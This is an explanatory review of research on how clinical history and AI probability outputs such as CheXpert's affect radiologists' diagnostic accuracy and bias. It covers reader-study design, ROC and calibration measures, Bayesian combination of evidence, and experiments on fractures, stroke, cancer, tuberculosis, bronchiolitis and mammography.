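# Radiologists' use of clinical history and AI predictions when reading images

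## How radiologists read images, and what history and AI predictions add

Radiologists are doctors who interpret medical images such as X-rays, CT scans and MRI scans. Another doctor, usually the one treating the patient, requests the image and gives a reason. The radiologist writes a report on the image, and the treating doctor acts on it. The radiologist normally also gets some clinical history, meaning what the hospital knows about the patient apart from the image: the referring doctor's notes, symptoms, vital signs and laboratory results. Increasingly, radiologists also see an AI prediction, which is the probability an AI system gives that a finding is present. Orenstein (2025), in *Getting Along With AI*, counted more than 700 AI tools cleared by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and quoted the Stanford radiologist Curtis Langlotz as saying that surveys suggest most radiology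 practices now use AI.

The radiologist has to turn all of this into one judgement. Researchers have argued since the 1960s over whether clinical history makes that judgement more accurate or biases it, and AI predictions raise much the same question.

### A white patch on a chest X-ray

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised experiment on clinical history and AI predictions. It gives an example of why two patients with near-identical images might need different reports if their histories differ. A chest X-ray shows an opacity, a pale patch where air-filled lung should look dark. The patch could be fluid, pus or blood. Pus from pneumonia is the likely explanation, and a history of persistent cough supports it. If the patient has no cough, cancer becomes more likely, because the patch may be blood.

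The example also separates the question of whether an opacity is there from the question of what caused it. Radiologists in the same experiment answered both, as Moehring, Kutwal and colleagues (2025) describe in *A Dataset for Understanding Radiologist-Artificial Intelligence Collaboration*. They first gave a probability that the lung showed any opacity, then broke it down by presumed cause, such as oedema (fluid), pneumonia or atelectasis (partial collapse of the lung). Radiologists can mostly tell from the image whether an opacity is there, but identifying its cause depends much more on information about the patient. The clinical history therefore probably helps less in a study that scores only whether an opacity is present.

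### What the history contains

*The effect of clinical information on radiology reporting* (Castillo, Steffens and colleagues, 2020), a systematic review, lists what a referring doctor may pass on: the current problem, past and coexisting illnesses, medication, allergies, the suspected diagnosis and the question the scan should answer. In Australia, where the reviewers work, the request form must identify the patient, name the examination and carry the referrer's signature and the date. The reviewers also call an adequate reason for the examination essential. A radiologist with time and access can also check the patient's record, which holds much more, including progress notes, examination findings and test results.

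Requests vary widely in how much detail they give. One sample printed by Agarwal and colleagues says only "Trauma". Another describes a 55-year-old man whose stomach empties too slowly, who had been vomiting and retching that day and had chest discomfort. His doctor was worried about a collapsed lung, a perforated gut, or air leaking into the middle of the chest. The longer note gives the radiologist specific things to look for, while "Trauma" gives little more than a reason to check for injuries.

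Requests can also be wrong. Lacson and colleagues (2018), in a study included in the review by Castillo and colleagues, compared the requests for 315 spinal MRI and abdominal CT scans with the notes in the patients' records. They judged that missing or inaccurate information in the requests could have affected the interpretation of 135 scans (43%). Studies of reading "with clinical history" therefore don't always test the same thing, because the history can be a word, a misleading sentence or a full chart.

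### What an AI system outputs

The AI that Agarwal and colleagues used in their experiment was CheXpert, a neural network from Stanford. Irvin, Rajpurkar and colleagues trained it on 224,316 chest X-rays from 65,240 patients (*CheXpert*, 2019). The network takes an X-ray of 320 by 320 pixels and gives a probability for each of fourteen observations, such as an enlarged heart, oedema or pneumonia. If there is both a frontal and a side view, it gives the higher of the two probabilities for each observation. The probabilities need not add up to 100%, since a patient can have several findings or none.

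The AI prediction does not take into account a patient's cough, temperature or blood count. One reason is that collections of patient histories are much harder to build than the large collections of images that already exist. Agarwal and colleagues point out that US privacy law requires people to go through written records by hand before anyone can release them.

An "image-only" system makes its predictions from the image alone, but the labels it learned from may reflect patients' clinical history. Irvin and colleagues labelled hundreds of thousands of X-rays with a program that searched existing hospital reports for mentions of each observation and marked it positive, negative or uncertain. The radiologists who wrote those reports would normally have had a request form in front of them. The observations included pneumonia, "despite being a clinical diagnosis", and it received 15,658 uncertain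 labels and only 4,576 positive ones. The chest X-ray system in *Effect of Reporting Mode and Clinical Experience on Radiologists' Gaze* (2025) learned from labels that radiologists entered while aware of each patient's history and other test results. An AI prediction of this sort is roughly an estimate of what radiologists with clinical information tend to report for similar-looking images, made without the current patient's history.

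Some tools show a flag as well as a probability. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), a study of how people work with AI on chest X-rays, participants saw a likelihood averaged over eight neural networks and a flag that read "present" once the likelihood reached 0.6. A flag is quicker to take in, but it looks the same at 0.61 and 0.99. Other products mark suspicious areas on the image or move urgent cases up the queue, and newer ones draft the report. *Closing the Performance Gap Between AI and Radiologists in Chest X-Ray Reporting* introduces one of these, called MAIRA-X. AI can also use the clinical history. AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration* covers a study in which researchers gave GPT-5, a general-purpose language model, clinical data and radiologists' written descriptions of the images.

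### How researchers score a reading

Sensitivity is the share of patients with a condition whom the reader calls positive. Specificity is the share of patients without it whom the reader calls negative. Suppose a radiologist reads X-rays of 1,000 patients, 150 of whom have pneumonia, with sensitivity and specificity both at 80%. The radiologist will catch 120 of the 150 and raise a false alarm for 170 of the other 850.

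There is a trade-off between sensitivity and specificity. A radiologist who decides to report every faint shadow will catch more pneumonia but also raise more false alarms, without getting any better at telling sick patients from healthy ones. A worrying clinical history could have the same effect, so a study that finds a rise in sensitivity alone does not show that the history helped.

Researchers avoid the problem by considering every possible cut-off. A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots sensitivity against the false-alarm rate (one minus specificity) as the cut-off moves from strict to lenient. The area under the curve (AUC) summarizes it as the chance that the reader ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1.0.

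AUC depends only on how cases are ranked, so it does not show whether the probabilities are all too high or too low. Halving every probability an AI system gives would leave its AUC unchanged. Calibration measures whether the probabilities match how often the finding is present. In a well-calibrated system, about 80 of every 100 cases given a probability of 80% have the finding. Good calibration is not enough either. A system that gave each of the 1,000 patients described above a 15% chance of pneumonia would be perfectly calibrated, but it would not help distinguish patients with pneumonia from those without it. Still, a radiologist who wants to combine an AI prediction with other evidence needs the probability to be about right.

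### The usual experiment

Most of the evidence comes from reader studies, in which radiologists read a fixed set of past cases under different conditions. Typically, each radiologist reads the same images twice, for example once with the clinical history and once without. Because the readers and images are the same, a difference in scores is unlikely to come from easier cases or better readers. Castillo and colleagues reviewed 20 studies, 16 of which used roughly this design.

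The obvious weakness of having radiologists read the same cases twice is that they may remember a case, or what its history said, the second time. The FDA's *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022), guidance for companies that test detection software, recommends at least four weeks between readings. It also describes a cross-over design, in which radiologists read half the cases first without the software and the other half first with it, so that any effect of the session itself cancels out. Not all studies have waited that long between readings. The gaps in those that Castillo and colleagues reviewed ranged from 30 minutes to six months. In *Enhancing radiology workflows through collaborative AI-assisted chest X-ray reporting*, three radiologists read 50 chest X-rays with and without the AI's output, with no fixed gap between readings. The researchers relied on shuffling the cases and balancing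 the order.

A reader study is also artificial in ways that no gap can fix. The readers know that no patient depends on them. Researchers also often include a high proportion of abnormal cases, since a realistic sample might contain too few for a useful measurement. The FDA warns that readers may notice this and change how they read. This is a fairly serious problem for research on clinical history, because radiologists use a history in large part to judge how likely disease is before they see the image. All readers, including those who are supposed to work without a history, can get some of that information from a set with many abnormal cases.

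Finally, researchers need a diagnostic standard, which is the set of answers they treat as correct when scoring. A biopsy or later follow-up can sometimes settle a case, but many chest findings have no such test, so researchers rely on a panel of experts instead.

### How the evidence ought to combine

Probability theory has a rule for combining a patient's history with an image. It starts from the pre-test probability, which is the probability of disease before anyone looks at the image. The strength of the image evidence is measured by its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable that appearance is if the disease is present than if it is absent. The radiologist described above makes a positive call in 80% of patients with pneumonia and 20% of patients without it, so a positive call has a likelihood ratio of 80/20, or 4.

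Bayes' rule is simplest in odds, the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is not:

odds after the image = odds before the image × likelihood ratio

A patient with a pre-test probability of 15% has odds of 0.15/0.85, or about 0.18. Multiplying by 4 gives odds of about 0.71, which is a probability of 41%. The earlier head count gives the same answer, since the radiologist flagged 290 patients, 120 of them correctly, and 120 out of 290 is 41%. This patient probably does not have pneumonia, even after a positive reading by a fairly good radiologist.

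Now suppose the request form lists a fever and a persistent cough, which raises the pre-test probability to 40%. The image and its likelihood ratio are the same, so the odds rise from 0.67 to 2.67, which is a probability of 73%.

Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. The log-odds of a probability p is the logarithm of p/(1−p). It is zero at 50%, negative below that and positive above it.

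| | Log-odds before the image | Added by the image | Log-odds after the image | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No history (15%) | −1.73 | +1.39 | −0.35 | 41% |
| Fever and cough (40%) | −0.41 | +1.39 | +0.98 | 73% |

The image adds 1.39 in both rows, and the history adds 1.33 (the difference between −1.73 and −0.41, allowing for rounding). In this made-up case, a line of history on the request form therefore counts nearly as much as the X-ray.

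The addition works only if each piece of evidence is independent of the others once one knows whether the disease is present. A radiologist who has read about the cough may judge the shadow more suspicious than the image alone warrants, and then the cough counts twice, once in the pre-test probability and again in the reading of the image. The AI prediction poses a similar problem because it comes from the same X-ray the radiologist is reading. If both have reacted to the same white patch, their agreement is weaker evidence than two independent clues, and adding both in full would make the radiologist overconfident.

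### Three proposals

Nobody expects radiologists to do these calculations at the workstation, and proposals for using history and AI predictions differ mainly in how closely they assume unaided judgement can approximate the results. The most familiar proposal is to give the radiologist all the available information. Extra information cannot on average hurt someone who applies Bayes' rule correctly, and Langlotz told Knowable Magazine that it should help because, if an AI tool finds 95% of lung nodules and radiologists find 90%, the radiologist will still catch some of the 5% that the tool misses.

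Another proposal is for the radiologist to commit to a probability without seeing the other evidence, and for a formula to combine the numbers afterwards. Alternatively, a hospital could divide the cases between the AI and the radiologist. Pranav Rajpurkar, who worked on both CheXpert and the experiment of Agarwal and colleagues, and the physician Eric Topol have argued for a similar approach in an editorial. According to Applied Radiology's *Reimagining AI in Radiology* (2025), they want clearly defined roles for radiologists and machines because blending AI into the radiologist's own work has largely fallen short.

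## The case for giving radiologists the clinical history

Chilcote (1990), in *Clinical history and visual assessment of diagnostic tests in radiology*, recalled research from the 1950s and 1960s in which experienced radiologists overlooked lesions that were obvious once someone had pointed them out. The lesions were visible on the film, so sharper pictures would not have prevented most of these errors. Chilcote, a radiologist at the Cleveland Clinic, blamed how people search and interpret images, and argued that a clinical history helps.

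### Why a history might help

The most general reason is that a history changes the pre-test probability, as the fever and cough did in the earlier pneumonia example. This would help even a radiologist who saw the same things on the image with or without the history. Kehn Yapp and colleagues at the University of Sydney, who reviewed the research in 2022, think this likely explains why radiologists read images better with a history, according to Health Imaging's *What impact do clinical histories have on radiologists' diagnostic performance?*

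A history may also change where the radiologist looks. Chilcote described eye-movement studies in which few radiologists searched X-rays in an orderly way. Readers left parts of the film unexamined, though which parts varied by reader, and often went back to abnormalities they had already found. A radiologist who knows where the patient hurts is less likely to skip that area.

A radiologist has to work out what a shadow on an X-ray is. Chilcote compared this to the well-known drawing that many people see as a vase until someone tells them to look for two faces. The shadow can be just as ambiguous, and radiologists interpret it by matching it to patterns they remember. The clinical history narrows down which patterns are worth considering.

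These effects are hard to separate in practice. A radiologist who knows that a patient's wrist hurts near the thumb will look there, will think a fracture there is more likely, and may interpret a faint line as a crack rather than a normal marking. One way to tell the effects apart is to vary when the radiologist gets the history. Under Bayes' rule, the order of the evidence doesn't affect the final probability, but the history can guide the radiologist's search only if it arrives before the search ends.

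### Two early chest X-ray experiments

Schreiber published one of the first experiments in 1963. Eleven readers interpreted 100 chest X-rays twice, four months apart, once with the clinical history and once without. They were significantly more accurate with the history (t = 2.65, p = 0.03). According to Castillo and colleagues, Schreiber gave no accuracy figures, so we can't tell how large the gain was.

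Doubilet and Herman reported a much larger effect in 1981. They chose seven chest X-rays with a total of eight subtle but unambiguous abnormalities and had readers interpret them with different histories. Readers found an abnormality 38% of the time when the history was unrelated to it and 84% of the time when the history hinted at it.

This increase is less impressive than it looks. The readers also made nine false-positive reports, all of findings suggested by the history, so some of the increase could have come from readers becoming more willing to report what they expected. The experiment also compared a helpful history with an irrelevant one, which may send a reader looking for the wrong thing. The gap between a helpful history and no history could well be smaller.

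### Knowing where it hurts

Small fractures are a good test of whether the clinical history helps radiologists look in the right place. A foot has 26 bones, and a crack in one may appear only as a faint line.

Berbaum's group at the University of Iowa ran an experiment on subtle limb fractures in 1988. Seven readers interpreted 40 X-ray examinations twice, four months apart, once with the injury's location and once without it. Castillo and colleagues report that the readers were significantly more accurate when they knew the location, and more confident in rating the abnormal cases.

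Rickett, Finlay and Jagger (1992), in *The importance of clinical details when reporting accident and emergency radiographs*, showed 50 sets of limb X-rays to five radiologists and two emergency doctors. Thirty sets had subtle injuries and 20 were controls. For half the sets, the readers knew exactly where the symptoms were. For the other half, they had only a general description, such as an injured hand. Six months later, they read all the sets again with the conditions reversed.

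Correct diagnoses rose from 253 out of 350 (72.3%) to 281 (80.3%) when the readers knew the exact location. In the injured patients alone, they rose from 68.1% to 81.4%, which is 28 more correct readings out of 210. That accounts for the entire gain, so the readers must have got about 79% of the controls right both times. If they had just become more willing to diagnose a fracture, they would have raised more false alarms on the controls.

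Sarwar, Wu and colleagues (2014), in *Graphic representation of clinical symptoms*, set a harder test, because their readers always had a written history. The two conditions differed only in whether readers also had a picture marking where the foot hurt. Seven radiologists read 226 foot examinations, 126 with one subtle fracture and 100 normal. As in Rickett and colleagues' experiment, the researchers swapped the conditions after six months.

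| | Written history only | Written history and picture |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 67% | 73% |
| Specificity | 93% | 94% |
| Confidence (1 to 10) | 8.1 | 8.4 |
| Time per examination | 53 seconds | 50 seconds |

The change in specificity could easily be chance, but the other three changes are statistically significant. The picture helped with the third metatarsal, one of the long bones in the middle of the foot, where radiologists missed 74% of fractures without it and 61% with it. Normal feet had pain marks too, so the radiologists were not simply reporting a fracture wherever they saw a mark. The gain of six percentage points is modest, and radiologists missed more than a quarter of the fractures even with the picture.

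### Before or after looking

Berbaum's group also tested whether readers need the history before they see the image. In 1994, nine readers interpreted 64 chest and abdominal X-rays of children under three conditions. They had only the child's age and sex, got the history before viewing the X-ray, or got it afterwards.

Castillo and colleagues report an accuracy of 0.675 without the history, 0.693 when it was given after the reader had looked at the image, and 0.745 when it was given beforehand. The gain from giving it afterwards was not statistically significant and was only about a quarter of the gain from giving it beforehand. One would not expect this difference if the history worked only by changing the pre-test probability.

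The result suggests that the history changed what the readers noticed. Another possible explanation is that the readers gave less weight than Bayes' rule requires to information that came late, because people are often reluctant to change an answer they have already given.

An earlier experiment by the same group supports the idea that a history affects what readers notice. In *Tentative diagnoses facilitate the detection of diverse lesions in chest radiographs*, Berbaum, Franken and colleagues (1986) gave readers possible diagnoses along with chest X-rays. Correct suggestions improved detection, while plausible but wrong ones led to very few false positives. The researchers concluded that an appropriate history improves perception as well as decision-making. However, Castillo and colleagues excluded this experiment from their review because they thought cause and effect were unclear and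 the outcome measurements were unreliable.

### Images that are hard to interpret

Clinical history helps with some findings more than others. In another 1988 experiment by Berbaum's group, six readers looked for abnormalities in 44 chest X-rays, with and without a tentative diagnosis. The diagnosis helped them detect complex lesions but not simple nodules, which are small round spots in the lung. The researchers used a lenient significance threshold of 0.1, so the result is suggestive at best. It makes sense, though, because knowing that a patient may have a nodule doesn't help the radiologist locate it, and a clear round spot is easier to interpret than a vague patch.

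Stroke gives a clearer example. *Influence of availability of clinical history on detection of early stroke* (Mullins, Lev and colleagues, 2002) compared radiologists' reports on 561 CT scans and 409 MRI scans with the patients' final diagnoses. CT often shows little in the first hours of a stroke. The CT reports were right 59% of the time when the request mentioned a suspected stroke and 47% of the time when it did not. Sensitivity was 52% with that history and 38% without it. On the type of MRI used for early stroke, sensitivity was about 95% whether or not the request mentioned a suspected stroke.

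By Bayes' rule, a history should matter more for CT than for MRI. Without a history of suspected stroke, the CT reports had a sensitivity of 38% and a specificity of 89%, so a positive report had a likelihood ratio of 38/11, or about 3.5. If MRI's sensitivity and specificity are both about 95%, its likelihood ratio is 19. The table shows the probability of stroke after each result for two made-up patients, with pre-test probabilities of 15% and 40%.

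| Result | Pre-test probability 15% | Pre-test probability 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Positive CT | 38% | 70% |
| Negative CT | 11% | 32% |
| Positive MRI | 77% | 93% |
| Negative MRI | 1% | 3% |

After a negative CT, the patient with the more worrying history still has nearly a one-in-three chance of having had a stroke, but a negative MRI makes a stroke unlikely in either patient.

Mullins and colleagues did not run a reader study or randomize which requests mentioned stroke. Patients whose doctors suspected stroke may have had larger strokes that were easier to see on CT. Some of the 12-point difference in accuracy could therefore be due to differences between the patients rather than to what the radiologists knew about them.

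Leslie, Jones and Goddard looked at a wider range of CT scans in 2000. Radiologists wrote 100 reports on 50 scans knowing only the patient's name, age and sex, and then saw the original request. They changed 19 of the reports, mostly for the better, although misleading requests made some worse. The researchers concluded that a history matters more as the examination becomes more complex. A CT scan of the abdomen shows many organs, and whatever is wrong usually has several possible explanations for the radiologist to rule in or out.

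The request also affects what radiologists report. Cohen and Ellett studied reports on X-rays of children with feeding tubes. Radiologists gave the position of the tube's tip in 134 of 141 reports (95%) when the request asked about the tube, but in only 4 of 13 (31%) when it did not. They may well have seen the tube in the other nine cases, but an unreported observation doesn't help the treating doctor decide whether it is safe to start feeding.

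### What the reviews found

In *Accuracy of Diagnostic Tests Read With and Without Clinical Information*, Loy and Irwig (2004) reviewed 16 studies in which the same readers interpreted the same tests with and without clinical information. Accuracy improved overall with the information, and no study showed a significant loss. In some studies, sensitivity rose without any fall in specificity, so readers caught more cases without raising more false alarms. They concluded that the usual practice of reading tests with clinical information seemed justified.

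Castillo and colleagues came to a similar conclusion in 2020. Of the 20 studies they reviewed, 16 measured accuracy in some way, and they counted only two of those as showing no change. That count is slightly too favorable, because they list a study of children's chest X-rays among those with a significant improvement, although their table shows that overall performance fell slightly. They gave the studies a median quality score of only 4 out of 9, and the studies differed too much for them to calculate an average effect.

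Yapp and colleagues' 2022 review covered 22 studies. Readers did better with the history in 15, about the same in six and worse in one. If history had no effect and each study used the usual 5% significance threshold, we would expect only about one of the 22 to show a significant difference in either direction. Researchers may be less likely to publish null results, but that tendency would have to be very strong to account for 15 improvements.

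The agreement between these reviews is less reassuring than it might seem, because they largely interpret the same old experiments, many of them on plain X-rays. Thirteen of the 16 accuracy studies in Castillo and colleagues' review date from 2002 or earlier, so they were already in print when Loy and Irwig did their search. Counting studies also doesn't show how large the benefit is, because a gain of three percentage points counts the same as one of 30.

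### Real and constructed histories

Ten of the studies in Loy and Irwig's review used patients' actual clinical information. In the other six, researchers made up plausible histories. The gains were smaller in the studies that used actual information.

A researcher who writes a history already knows the diagnosis and can include the symptom that points to it. Suppose researchers mention fever and cough in 90% of the pneumonia cases and 10% of the others. A history that mentions them then has a likelihood ratio of 9 and raises the probability of pneumonia from 15% to 61%. If real request forms mention these symptoms for 40% of patients with pneumonia and 20% of those without, the likelihood ratio is only 2, and the probability rises from 15% to 26%. Even a radiologist who uses both histories equally well would therefore gain less from the real one.

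Experiments with constructed histories show what radiologists can do with good information, but hospitals need to know how radiologists do with the information they actually get, which is often poor. In *Can radiology requisition quality reflect clinical reasoning?*, a radiologist graded 1,291 requests for emergency CT scans made in 2024 and rated only 22% adequate and 66% "considerably limited". In *Incomplete Radiology Requests Are the Norm*, El Hajjami, Bouktib and colleagues (2025) found that a third of 400 requests at a hospital in Marrakech did not give the clinical purpose of the examination, and only 35% mentioned earlier scans.

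Real histories can still make a substantial difference, but results vary. McNeil and colleagues (1983) had four readers interpret 89 head CT scans with and without all the information available when the doctor requested the scan. Accuracy was just 3.3% higher with the information. In *Impact of clinical history on film interpretation* (1992), Song, Song and colleagues gave eight readers the original request and the patient's chart for 109 X-ray cases, about half of them normal. The average AUC rose from 0.75 to 0.84, but these readers had far more information than a request form provides. They also always read the X-rays without the history first, then with it a month later, so some of the improvement may have come from seeing the X-rays a second time.

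Supporters of clinical history see the smaller gains with real histories as a reason to improve the histories. Doshi and colleagues gave two radiologists questionnaires in which 100 patients with abdominal pain had described their symptoms, past surgery and where it hurt. With the questionnaires, one radiologist identified the cause of the pain in seven more patients and the other in four more. At another hospital, Qureishi and colleagues introduced guidelines on what doctors should write when requesting CT scans of the bone around the ear. The share of reports that gave a diagnosis or ruled out an important complication rose from 52% to 94%. Other changes at the hospital may have contributed to the rise, but both results suggest that poor requests leave out information radiologists could use.

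### Newer studies with real patient information

In *Value of Clinical Information on Radiology Reports in Oncological Imaging* (2022), Schön, Sinzig and colleagues tested how real request information affected radiologists' reading of CT scans from 64 patients with cancer and 20 without. They removed any suspected diagnosis from the requests so that the radiologists could not copy the referring doctor's answer. Three radiologists read the scans first without the information and then with it at least three months later.

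The radiologists' accuracy in detecting the original tumour rose from 77% to 87%. Sensitivity rose from 73% to 83% and specificity from 92% to 98%, so they detected more tumours without raising more false alarms. The gain was largest for lung cancer, where the detection rate rose from 63% to 89%. For liver cancer it fell from 74% to 70%, which could easily be chance. The radiologists did not get significantly better at finding cancer that had spread. As in the experiment by Song and colleagues, the reading with information always came second.

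In *Diagnostic performance of chest radiography for pediatric tuberculosis* (Hernanz-Lobo, Gómez-Valverde and colleagues, 2025), three readers, each with more than 15 years of experience, reread the chest X-rays of 75 Spanish children after learning each child's age and symptoms, and whether the child had been near someone with tuberculosis. Sensitivity rose from 39% to 50%, and specificity from 88% to 97%.

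The information affected the readers differently. One had been diagnosing tuberculosis too often, and with the information this reader's specificity rose from 76% to 94% while sensitivity fell from 57% to 50%. The other two had been missing most cases, and their sensitivity rose from 33% to 57% and from 26% to 43%. The three readers' results became more similar. If the information had simply made readers more suspicious, the first reader would also have diagnosed more cases.

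However, the diagnostic standard probably made these gains look larger than they were. Many of the children with tuberculosis in the wider study had no laboratory confirmation. Doctors could diagnose them partly from their symptoms and contact with an infectious person, the same information the readers later received. The comparison group also included healthy children chosen because they had no fever or breathing symptoms. A reader could have improved by paying attention to the symptoms and ignoring the X-ray.

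Zontul, Kaya and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of Clinical Knowledge on the Evaluation of Sacroiliac Joint Radiography*, measured agreement between two rheumatologists reading X-rays of the joints between the spine and pelvis. The rheumatologists agreed on whether joint damage met the usual criteria in 92% of the 64 patients when they had clinical information, and in 77% when they didn't. This is encouraging for doctors who worry that a reading depends on who does it, but it doesn't show that the readings became more accurate, because two people who rely on the same information may agree more often even when they are both wrong.

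### Trainees and experts

Less experienced readers seem to gain more from a clinical history. In Schön and colleagues' study, a resident with one year of experience detected tumours with 70% accuracy without the clinical information and 86% with it. The two senior radiologists, with 10 and 15 years of experience, improved by six or seven points, and neither change was statistically significant. With the information, the resident did about as well as the most experienced radiologist did without it. Song and colleagues, whose eight readers included six residents, also advised beginners in particular to get the history whenever they read X-rays.

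Chilcote's account of how people search an image suggests why a clinical history helps beginners more. Experienced readers tend to focus on the abnormal area almost immediately, while beginners scan the image without any clear pattern. Knowing where the patient hurts can direct beginners to the suspicious area. Berbaum's group found a similar difference between radiologists and equally experienced orthopaedic surgeons. Both groups detected fractures better with a history, but the surgeons depended on it much more, and without it they did worse than the radiologists.

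The evidence on this is thin, since Schön and colleagues included only one resident, who may not be typical. That resident's sensitivity for cancer in the lymph nodes also rose from 42% to 74% with the information, while specificity fell from 92% to 89%, so a beginner who detects more cancers may also raise more false alarms. Experts do not always benefit. In *Machine Learning Applied to Pre-Operative Computed-Tomography-Based Radiomic Features*, clinical data did not significantly improve three experienced radiologists' ability to tell benign from malignant tumours of the uterus. But two of the three tuberculosis readers, who were also experts, became much better at finding the disease once they knew something about the child.

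## The case for reading the image before or without the history

Radiologists who distrust the clinical history usually accept that it contains useful information, but they worry about its effect on the reading. A radiologist who expects pneumonia may see it in a shadow that would otherwise look normal. The treating doctor, who already knows about the patient's cough, may then take the report as new evidence when it partly reflects the cough. In *The correlation of feature identification and category judgments in diagnostic radiology*, Norman, Brooks and colleagues (1992) write that radiologists regularly face the dilemma of whether to read the request before the film.

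### Seeing signs that fit the history

Norman and colleagues tested this concern using bronchiolitis, a viral illness that inflames the small airways of very young children. Radiologists look for five signs of it on a chest X-ray: over-inflated lungs, thickened airway walls, streaks near the centre of the chest, partial collapse, and air spaces full of fluid or pus. Other illnesses can also cause each of these signs, so the X-ray is often ambiguous.

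Four expert pediatric radiologists read 50 chest X-rays, half from children with bronchiolitis and half from children without lung disease. Each X-ray came with a history of either "fever, cough, and tachypnea" (rapid breathing) or "preoperative screen in a well child". The 24 clear-cut X-rays always came with the true history, so that the radiologists wouldn't suspect that some histories were false. For each of the 26 difficult X-rays, two radiologists got the true history and the other two got the false one.

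The history changed the signs the radiologists reported as well as their diagnoses. On the difficult X-rays of healthy children, they reported each sign 28% of the time on average when the history mentioned fever and cough, but 14% when it described a well child. On the difficult X-rays of children with bronchiolitis, the history made no significant difference. Four first-year residents who did the same experiment were about as easily influenced as the experts.

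The change in reported signs is more worrying than the change in diagnosis. When a report lists over-inflated lungs and thickened airway walls, these look like evidence from the image for bronchiolitis, but they are weaker evidence if the radiologist reported them only because the request mentioned a cough.

Withholding the history would not have solved the problem entirely. In an earlier round, three experts read the same X-rays twice, a week apart, with no history. In 16 of the 150 pairs of readings, a radiologist gave a different answer on all five signs the second time, and in 14 of those 16 all five changes went in the same direction. If the radiologists had judged each sign separately, we would expect that in only about one of the 16. They seem to have formed an overall impression from the image, as they can from a history, and then interpreted doubtful signs to match it.

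Norman and colleagues did not conclude that the history did harm. Their comparison with the earlier round suggested that the well-child history had removed false alarms more than the fever history had added them. They warned that this was uncertain, because a set of X-rays in which half the children had bronchiolitis would make any reader suspect it. They also saw nothing wrong with radiologists being influenced by histories that are normally true.

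In *Effect of Clinical History on the Interpretation of Chest Radiographs*, Babcook, Norman and Coblentz (1993) drew a stronger conclusion from similar results: radiologists apparently see features of bronchiolitis even on normal X-rays when the history suggests it. According to Castillo and colleagues, false positives rose and overall performance fell slightly. This experiment also had four readers and 50 X-rays, and the two papers share three authors, so they probably describe the same experiment and shouldn't count as separate confirmations.

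### Extra tests and false reassurance

In an experiment led by Joann Elmore (University of Washington, 1996), ten radiologists with between 18 months and 20 years of experience read mammograms from 100 women twice, five months apart. They had each woman's detailed history for one reading and only her age for the other. The researchers called a history "alerting" if it mentioned a lump, nipple discharge or another abnormality the woman had noticed, or a family history of breast cancer.

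The radiologists recommended more follow-up tests for women without cancer who had an alerting history, and fewer for women with cancer whose history was not alarming. Elmore said in an announcement that radiologists were "much less accurate" when they knew the history, although the announcement begins by calling the effect "small but significant".

These two kinds of error don't show that the history does harm overall. Even a radiologist who uses the history perfectly will make both, because some healthy women have lumps and some women with cancer have no warning signs. That radiologist will also catch more cancers in women with lumps and order fewer needless tests for women without them.

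In a made-up example, 100 of 1,000 women have cancer, and 60% of the women with cancer and 20% of the others have an alerting history. An alerting history makes radiologists 10 percentage points more likely to recommend tests, and any other history makes them 10 points less likely.

| | Alerting history | Other history | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women with cancer sent for tests | +6 | −4 | +2 |
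| Women without cancer sent for tests | +18 | −72 | −54 |

As Elmore and colleagues feared, the history causes 18 needless tests and four missed cancers, but the radiologists still do better with it in both groups. The result would be worse if alerting histories were almost as common in healthy women as in women with cancer. A family history, for example, is a much weaker sign of cancer than a lump.

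### Wrong histories

Elmore's group also showed the radiologists five of the cases a third time with a deliberately false history. On average, four of the ten radiologists changed their earlier diagnosis, but only one changed an earlier recommendation about a biopsy, the decision that mattered most to the patient.

Real requests are sometimes wrong too. According to Castillo and colleagues, ten of the 19 CT reports that radiologists changed in the experiment by Leslie, Jones and Goddard became more accurate, but reports became less accurate in three of the five cases where the request was wrong. More reports improved than worsened, but that could change in a hospital where more requests are wrong.

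Misleading information can have a larger effect on how doctors read other kinds of images. *Systematic review* (Boone, Halligan and colleagues, 2011) describes an experiment by Bytzer at a medical conference, where 129 doctors gave diagnoses from images of the inside of the stomach. Two of the five cases were identical but came with misleading information about the patient. Only 23% of the doctors gave the same diagnosis both times. Some of the others might have changed their answer anyway, since even Norman and colleagues' experts often disagreed with themselves when they had no history.

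Doctors do not automatically accept the diagnosis a request suggests. In the earlier chest X-ray experiment by Berbaum and colleagues, plausible but wrong diagnoses led to very few false positives. The results may differ because Norman and colleagues gave false histories only with X-rays chosen for being hard to interpret. A wrong history probably does most harm when the radiologist is undecided after looking at the image, which is also when a correct one is most useful.

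### Expecting disease

A history can also change how much disease a radiologist expects to find. In *Increasing Prevalence Expectation in Thoracic Radiology Leads to Overcall* (Littlefair, Mello-Thoms and colleagues, 2016), 33 radiologists searched 47 chest X-rays for signs of cancer, ten of which showed a single nodule. Each radiologist read the set under two of three conditions: a history of previous cancer, no history, or a note that the X-ray was for a visa application.

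Specificity was significantly lower with the cancer history than with the visa note, so the radiologists raised more false alarms. The researchers found no significant difference in how often radiologists located the nodules, or in an overall score similar to AUC. But with only ten nodules, the experiment could easily have missed a modest improvement in detection.

The design made it almost impossible for the history to help, because the X-rays were the same under every condition and the history was unrelated to which ones contained a nodule. It could only make radiologists more or less willing to report one. In a hospital, someone who has had cancer is more likely than a visa applicant to have a suspicious nodule, and a radiologist should accept more false alarms to avoid missing it. Castillo and colleagues also thought the conditions were too extreme to reflect ordinary practice.

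Other experiments changed the proportion of abnormal cases instead of the history, but Boone and colleagues found only three. In one, by Egglin and Feinstein, six readers looked for blood clots on X-rays of the lung arteries. When the proportion of cases with clots rose from 20% to 60%, sensitivity rose from 60% to 75%. In the other two, Gur's group varied the proportion of abnormal chest X-rays from 2% to 28% with 14 readers and found no significant change in AUC.

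Both results can be right, since a reader who expects more disease may call more cases positive without ranking them any better. But Boone and colleagues considered the evidence too limited to guide the design of reader studies. They found no experiment that tested the effect of telling readers how common disease is in the set. They also excluded studies of individual patients' histories, so their review is only indirect evidence about the effect of those histories.

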